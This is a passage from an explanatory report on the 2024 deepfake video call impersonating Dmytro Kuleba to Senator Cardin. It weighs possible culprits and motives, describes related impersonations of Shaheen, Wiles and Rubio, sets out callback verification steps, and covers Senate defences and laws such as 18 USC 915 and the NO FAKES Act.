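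A more likely explanation is that the call failed. As far as anyone has reported, Cardin hung up before the caller got him to comment on a candidate. His views on missiles were already public, so a video of the call would mainly have shown a senator becoming suspicious. The pair failed to fool the British culture secretary Nadine Dorries in 2022, Firstpost reported. In 2021 the real Volkov said they had used his name in an unsuccessful attempt to arrange a call with a European security body, according to The Moscow Times (2021).

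Still, they do not publish only their successful calls. Duda also ended his call, yet they published it and Russian media covered it widely, as the BBC report in Saudi Gazette (2022) noted. But by their own account he had already been very candid, so the 2021 call to Cardin is a better comparison. They published it although he had said almost nothing of interest. They also published the Habeck call, which was largely incoherent because of technical problems.

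The missing recording is weak evidence against the pair having made the call. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they release half of their calls that end badly and that an intelligence service releases none. Someone who first thought the pair three times as likely as a service to be behind the call should now think them one and a half times as likely. The comparison also depends on what the service wanted, because a service seeking a propaganda clip would have had as little to publish as the pair did.

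Another possibility is that the pair worked with the Russian state. An official could have suggested Cardin as a target, supplied his contact details or paid for better software, while the pair handled the conversation. Kuznetsov has said that friends sometimes suggest whom to call. Nothing publicly known about the Cardin call distinguishes this possibility from the pair acting alone, and even a recording of it on their channel would not do so.

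Russia may not have been behind the call, since people elsewhere have also made hoax calls to politicians. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) opens with a caller who posed as Hugo Chávez, exchanged pleasantries with Fidel Castro, and then burst into a tirade against him. If the caller to Cardin was an American trying to embarrass a Democrat before the election, that would explain the questions about a candidate, but it would less easily explain the demand about missiles. A comedian from another country would probably have claimed credit by now.

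Vovan and Lexus are the most likely suspects, with or without help from the Russian state, but a Russian intelligence service acting without them is a serious alternative. Nearly all the evidence against the pair is that the call resembled their other calls, which someone else could have studied and copied. Investigators would need more direct evidence, such as records from the email provider and Zoom, and even those might lead only to a false account and a rented server.

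### What the caller wanted

The people who spoke to Punchbowl suspected a propaganda operation, in which the caller would goad a powerful senator into endorsing a major escalation of the war. Cardin already supported the strikes publicly, so his endorsement would have been less newsworthy. But a video of him promising missiles to a Ukrainian in private would still have looked like a secret being exposed, and it would have lent support to Putin's warning about such strikes.

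The caller could have edited even a careful answer to make it useful. When Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the pair that European leaders were tired of the war, pro-Kremlin outlets used the remark as evidence that Western support was collapsing, according to EUvsDisinfo. If Cardin had expressed doubts about the strikes, the caller could have used those instead.

Llewellyn suggested that the caller wanted a comment on a candidate, which better explains why the caller turned to the election. A private criticism of Harris by a senior Democrat would have embarrassed her campaign, and a harsh remark about Trump could have been used to claim that Democrats and Ukraine were working against him. ODNI warned in its update that foreign actors might release supposed leaks or pass material through prominent figures. The warning was about AI-generated material, but a genuine remark obtained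 by deception would have been harder to dismiss because Cardin could not have denied saying it.

The same recording could have served both aims. Bučiūnas (2025) argues in *From an Art Form to a Weapon* that such impersonation can discredit influential figures and split societies over what they say. By asking about both the war and the election, the caller had two chances to draw a discrediting or divisive remark from Cardin.

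The caller is less likely to have wanted information. In 2018, someone posing as a Latvian diplomat did seek information from Senator Jeanne Shaheen's staff about US sanctions on Russia, and tried to arrange a call between her and Latvia's foreign minister. But a caller seeking information from Cardin would have done better to ask what Biden had privately told senators or when he would decide, and nothing in the published extracts from the notice suggests that this caller did.

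The difference between seeking information and making propaganda would have mattered little to Vovan and Lexus. They told RIA Novosti that they want to obtain important political information and show politicians as they really are, and they do both by publishing what people tell them. An intelligence service seeking secrets, by contrast, would have had strong reason to keep Cardin talking and never let him learn that the call was fake.

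The caller might also have wanted to make American officials warier of Ukrainians. McFaul thought the calls in his name were "obviously designed to undermine Ukraine's diplomatic and war efforts". Each exposed fake call gives officials more reason to doubt genuine ones. But that would be an odd main purpose for this call, because the caller seems to have tried hard to get an answer before Cardin found him out.

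## How the Senate responded, and later impersonations of officials

Senate aides received two warnings in the week of September 23, 2024. Llewellyn sent the Senate notice to leadership aides and the security chiefs of Senate committees, Punchbowl News reported. She told staff to make sure meeting requests were authentic and predicted that "other attempts will be made in the coming weeks", according to AP.

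The separate cybersecurity alert about impostors representing a foreign dignitary had less detail but described a wider problem, an "active social engineering campaign". The impostors asked for an official video call and used "existing relationships and other known information" to seem legitimate. Punchbowl did not report who wrote the alert or how many offices the impostors had approached.

Stars and Stripes reported that committee staff had instructions to be more careful with outside messages, especially the phone numbers and email addresses of people claiming to be powerful. Kuleba's advice was to "always verify the source and not tell the truth to strangers".

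None of the published advice explains how to check a request. A careful aide could have examined the sender's address, found nothing odd and accepted the call.

### The fake Latvian diplomat

Years earlier, Senator Jeanne Shaheen's staff had caught a similar attempt before the call. Punchbowl dates the case to 2018, when it became public, but Valley News reported that it happened over a few days in November 2017.

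A man calling himself Arturs Vaiders, "second secretary of the state protocol", emailed Shaheen's office to offer a phone call with Latvia's foreign minister. He proposed to discuss US sanctions on Russia and Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company. Both subjects were relevant to Shaheen, who supported the sanctions and had championed a ban on Kaspersky software in government. Her staff suggested a date and time, but then began to find the request strange and contacted the Latvian embassy, which told them it was fake. They declined the call and reported it to the FBI.

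Nothing the impostor is known to have done required AI. The Daily Beast obtained audio as well as emails, according to The Hill's *Impersonator contacted Dem senator seeking information about Russia sanctions*, but Vaiders was an unknown official, so the impostor didn't need to imitate his voice. The call with the foreign minister never went ahead, so no one had to play him. In the approach to Cardin, too, AI would have been useful only once the impostor had to appear as a man the senator knew.

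Shaheen's staff were alert, but they were also lucky that the email seemed odd, since the one to Cardin's office apparently did not. Offices that check only requests that seem suspicious will miss well-written fakes.

### Checking a caller before the call

Walker, whose 2022 study for the Institute for Security and Technology lists successful hoax calls to national leaders and ministers, blamed poor procedure more than clever technology. In March 2022, the British defence secretary Ben Wallace spoke to an impostor posing as Ukraine's prime minister. Someone claiming to be an embassy aide had emailed a different government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. This probably made the request look more official, although nobody seems to have verified it. Walker also thought leaders overestimate how well they know each other. In 2018, a caller reached President Trump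 by posing as Senator Bob Menendez, Cardin's predecessor as committee chair.

Walker recommended better screening, encryption keys and voice recognition software. Voice recognition has since become less reliable because voice conversion can fool it. Keys are more reliable because they can tie a call to a particular device, whatever face is on the screen, but both sides have to set them up in advance.

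Walker did not spell out what better screening would involve. The FBI supplied most of the steps in a warning it issued in May 2025. They amount to out-of-band verification, which means checking a person's identity through a separate channel already known to be genuine. For a senator's office, the routine could go like this:

1. Before offering a time, staff find a phone number for the person in their own records or another independent source, and call it. They don't use any number or link in the request.
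2. If they have no number they trust, they ask the person's embassy or foreign ministry, again through contact details they have found themselves.
3. Once they reach the real person, they agree on a question or phrase, and the senator asks for it at the start of the video call.

Calling back works even against a perfect deepfake because it doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds. But a caller can claim the matter is too urgent to wait. The pair who reached President Duda in 2022 rang within hours of a deadly missile strike, when his staff had good reason to put an ally through. A rule that covers every caller helps because a junior aide then doesn't have to decide whether to offend a president.

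Private phones are a bigger gap, because a message on a politician's own phone may never pass through the office. In *Haiman Wong Senate Appropriations Committee Testimony on Enhancing Cybersecurity Support*, Schuman, Wong and Vitka described personal accounts as "vulnerable side doors" into the Senate. If an attacker has taken over a genuine account, any reply to it goes to the attacker, so the sender's identity has to be checked through a different channel.

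The embassy step is weaker for people who have left office, since their old ministry no longer arranges their calls. It can also fail if the officials have been fooled. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Vovan and Lexus in 2026 had been introduced by a real Ukrainian official.

Agreeing on a verification question is hard with someone new, but people who know each other can make one up on the spot. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped an impostor by asking about a book, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. This fails if the answer is public or in a hacked inbox.

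### Where the routine would have stopped Cardin's caller

Cardin's staff would probably have learned little from checking the email address, because Kuleba had just lost his official one. Calling Kuleba on another number would have exposed the impostor, but it is not publicly known whether the staff had one.

Even without a phone number for Kuleba, Cardin's staff could have checked with Ukraine's embassy or the State Department, and that would very likely have stopped the call. The embassy no longer worked for Kuleba, but it could surely have reached him, as he had been foreign minister two weeks earlier. Cardin would not have joined the call if his staff had contacted the State Department beforehand, rather than afterward as they did.

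If both checks had somehow failed, Cardin could have opened the call by asking about his last meeting with Kuleba, before the question about missiles came up. That test is less certain, because an impostor could claim to have forgotten the meeting and a busy diplomat might really have forgotten it.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes warn targets before an impostor calls. After the missile strike in Poland, Latvia's Constitutional Protection Bureau (SAB) learned that impostors planned to call NATO's secretary general posing as the Latvian president, and the Latvian prime minister posing as Polish President Duda. The bureau alerted the officials in time, according to The Baltic Times' *SAB prevents plans by "pranksters" to contact Karins*. Such warnings protect even officials who don't verify a caller's identity, but only when someone discovers the plan.

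### The false Wiles and the false Rubio

In spring 2025, senators, governors and business leaders got messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone. Senator Rick Scott said he took a call from someone who sounded like her, according to the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio deepfake scam underscores the ‘explosion’ of AI voice impersonation*.

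The FBI's May warning described a campaign that had begun in April. Impostors claiming to be senior US officials sent texts and AI-generated voice messages, often to other current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, they might send a link that was supposedly for moving to another messaging platform but gave them access to the victim's account.

In mid-June someone posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio to three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reported that the impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and texted another an invitation to talk there. The State Department thought the impostor was probably seeking information or access to accounts. Dailyfly's *Rubio impersonator used AI voice technology to call high-level U.S. officials*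 reported that the Signal account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal users can choose any display name, so an official who checked this one closely, as Senate committee staff had been told to check addresses, would have been reassured.

The Rubio impersonation was technically less ambitious than the call to Cardin, because an impostor can script a voicemail and redo it until it sounds right, and nobody can interrupt with a question. One US official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*. The Cipher Brief (2025) nevertheless wrote that the recordings had deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers. That seems to be a misreading, since the State Department's cable said only that the impostor had contacted five people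 in total, including the ministers.

Impersonators did not always need AI. That same month, someone used Telegram to pose as Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee. The impostor asked Representative Eric Burlison and former representative George Santos to install a suspicious app, supposedly for a project with Melania Trump, according to AlterNet's *'Nefarious efforts'*. Burlison ignored the request.

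Senator James Risch, who by then held Cardin's old post as committee chair, told NOTUS in July 2025 that members of his panel had been getting more fraudulent calls over the previous six months. He gave no figures, and the increase may partly reflect senators becoming better at noticing such calls. Risch said he always asked Rubio, "Is this really you, Marco?" when they spoke, but an impostor would just answer yes. He used a more reliable check when someone called to say that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to talk to him. Risch phoned John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to ask whether there was an emergency, and learned that others had received similar calls.

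The FBI revised its account that December in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025). It traced the activity back to at least 2023, before the Cardin call, and added members of Congress to the list of people impersonated. Some impostors asked about trade and security policy, much as Cardin's caller had asked about missiles, though the FBI did not connect the cases. Others asked for an introduction to an associate, or for a code that would let them copy the victim's contact list, which could give them names and relationships to use in later attempts.

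By July 2026 the FBI was warning the public that scammers were using generated video to pose as company executives, police and other authority figures in real-time chats. The technique had seemed close to state of the art when someone tried it on Cardin, but ordinary fraudsters were now using it. No similar video call to a member of Congress seems to have become public in 2026, although an office that was fooled or embarrassed might not disclose one.

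### Deceiving voters is a different problem

The best-known political deepfakes of 2026 targeted voters. Before the November midterms, a pro-Russian bot network spread videos in which fake versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Another network, which researchers linked to Russian military intelligence, spread a false accusation of sexual assault against Senate candidate James Talarico. One post with such a video drew more than 1.3 million views.

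Whoever made these videos did not have to answer questions from viewers or produce very good fakes. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth, called one aimed at the candidate Sherrod Brown a "fairly low-tech fake" in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Because the videos were public, Farid could analyse them, other researchers could trace the accounts that shared them, and X could take down the original posts. Outsiders have not had the chance to examine the Cardin call.

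The impostors' aims also differed, since the videos attributed false statements to someone, whereas Cardin's caller wanted to elicit real statements from a senator. A senator's office can also telephone the person who is supposedly speaking to check, which voters cannot do.

### What the Senate offers now

In April 2026 Jennifer A. Hemingway, the sergeant at arms responsible for the Senate's physical and cyber security, told a Senate subcommittee about a new privacy service. The service finds the personal details of senators, their families and staff online and asks websites to remove them (*Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, 2026). Senators and their spouses already held 112 licences for it. Hemingway expected the service to make impersonation and social engineering harder.

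It might hinder someone collecting private phone numbers, but it would hardly have slowed Cardin's caller, who could have prepared using news reports. Hemingway's office also sends a weekly summary of emerging threats to offices that want one, and this could include warnings about impostors. Her testimony does not mention deepfakes or a procedure for verifying callers, though the Senate may have such a procedure and keep it private.

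Other proposals were mainly about securing accounts. Schuman and colleagues asked the subcommittee for about $500,000 to give staff tools such as password managers and security keys. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Senator Ron Wyden complained in June 2025 that the FBI "has yet to provide effective defensive guidance", and he wanted more urgent advice on protecting phones. Better-protected phones would make it harder to steal contact lists like Wiles's, but they would not help a senator recognize an impostor on Zoom.

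### Which laws would reach the caller

Posing as a foreign official is already a federal crime in some circumstances. Under *18 USC 915*, someone who does it "with intent to defraud" can get up to ten years in prison. But the official must be "duly accredited as such to the United States", which describes an ambassador much better than a foreign minister, and Kuleba was no longer foreign minister. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent to defraud when the caller had asked for opinions. The U.S. Code has a separate offence for posing as a US official, which might apply to the Rubio impostor but not to the Kuleba one.

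In 2025 President Trump signed a law against posting AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, but it does not cover calls like this one.

The NO FAKES Act comes closer. It would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing one without consent, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), and it does not appear to have passed since.

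Even if the NO FAKES Act had been law in 2024, the right would have belonged to Kuleba, as the person imitated, so Cardin could not have sued. It is also doubtful that the bill covers a private call. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* refers to replicas in audiovisual works or sound recordings, and to liability for distributing them. A face swap that an impostor streams to one office and never saves may not count as either. Holland & Knight's wording also includes producing a replica, which suggests a somewhat wider reach. The bill would apply much more clearly if the caller had published the video. It would probably not apply to a look-alike in makeup, even one who deceived the senator just as well.

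Senator Josh Hawley told NOTUS that he wanted mandatory labels on AI content, but an impostor would leave them off. Representative Ted Lieu's office cited the Wiles and Rubio cases in support of a bill against scammers who use AI. The bill is better suited to people who steal money or accounts than to someone seeking an embarrassing quotation.

To enforce any of these laws, investigators would still have to find the caller. They can do that in fraud cases. In 2026, for example, federal prosecutors charged three men over a $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026). Cardin's caller is not known to have asked for money, so there may be no payment to trace. If he was a Russian citizen in Russia, an American indictment would be unlikely to bring him to court, because Russia does not extradite its citizens.
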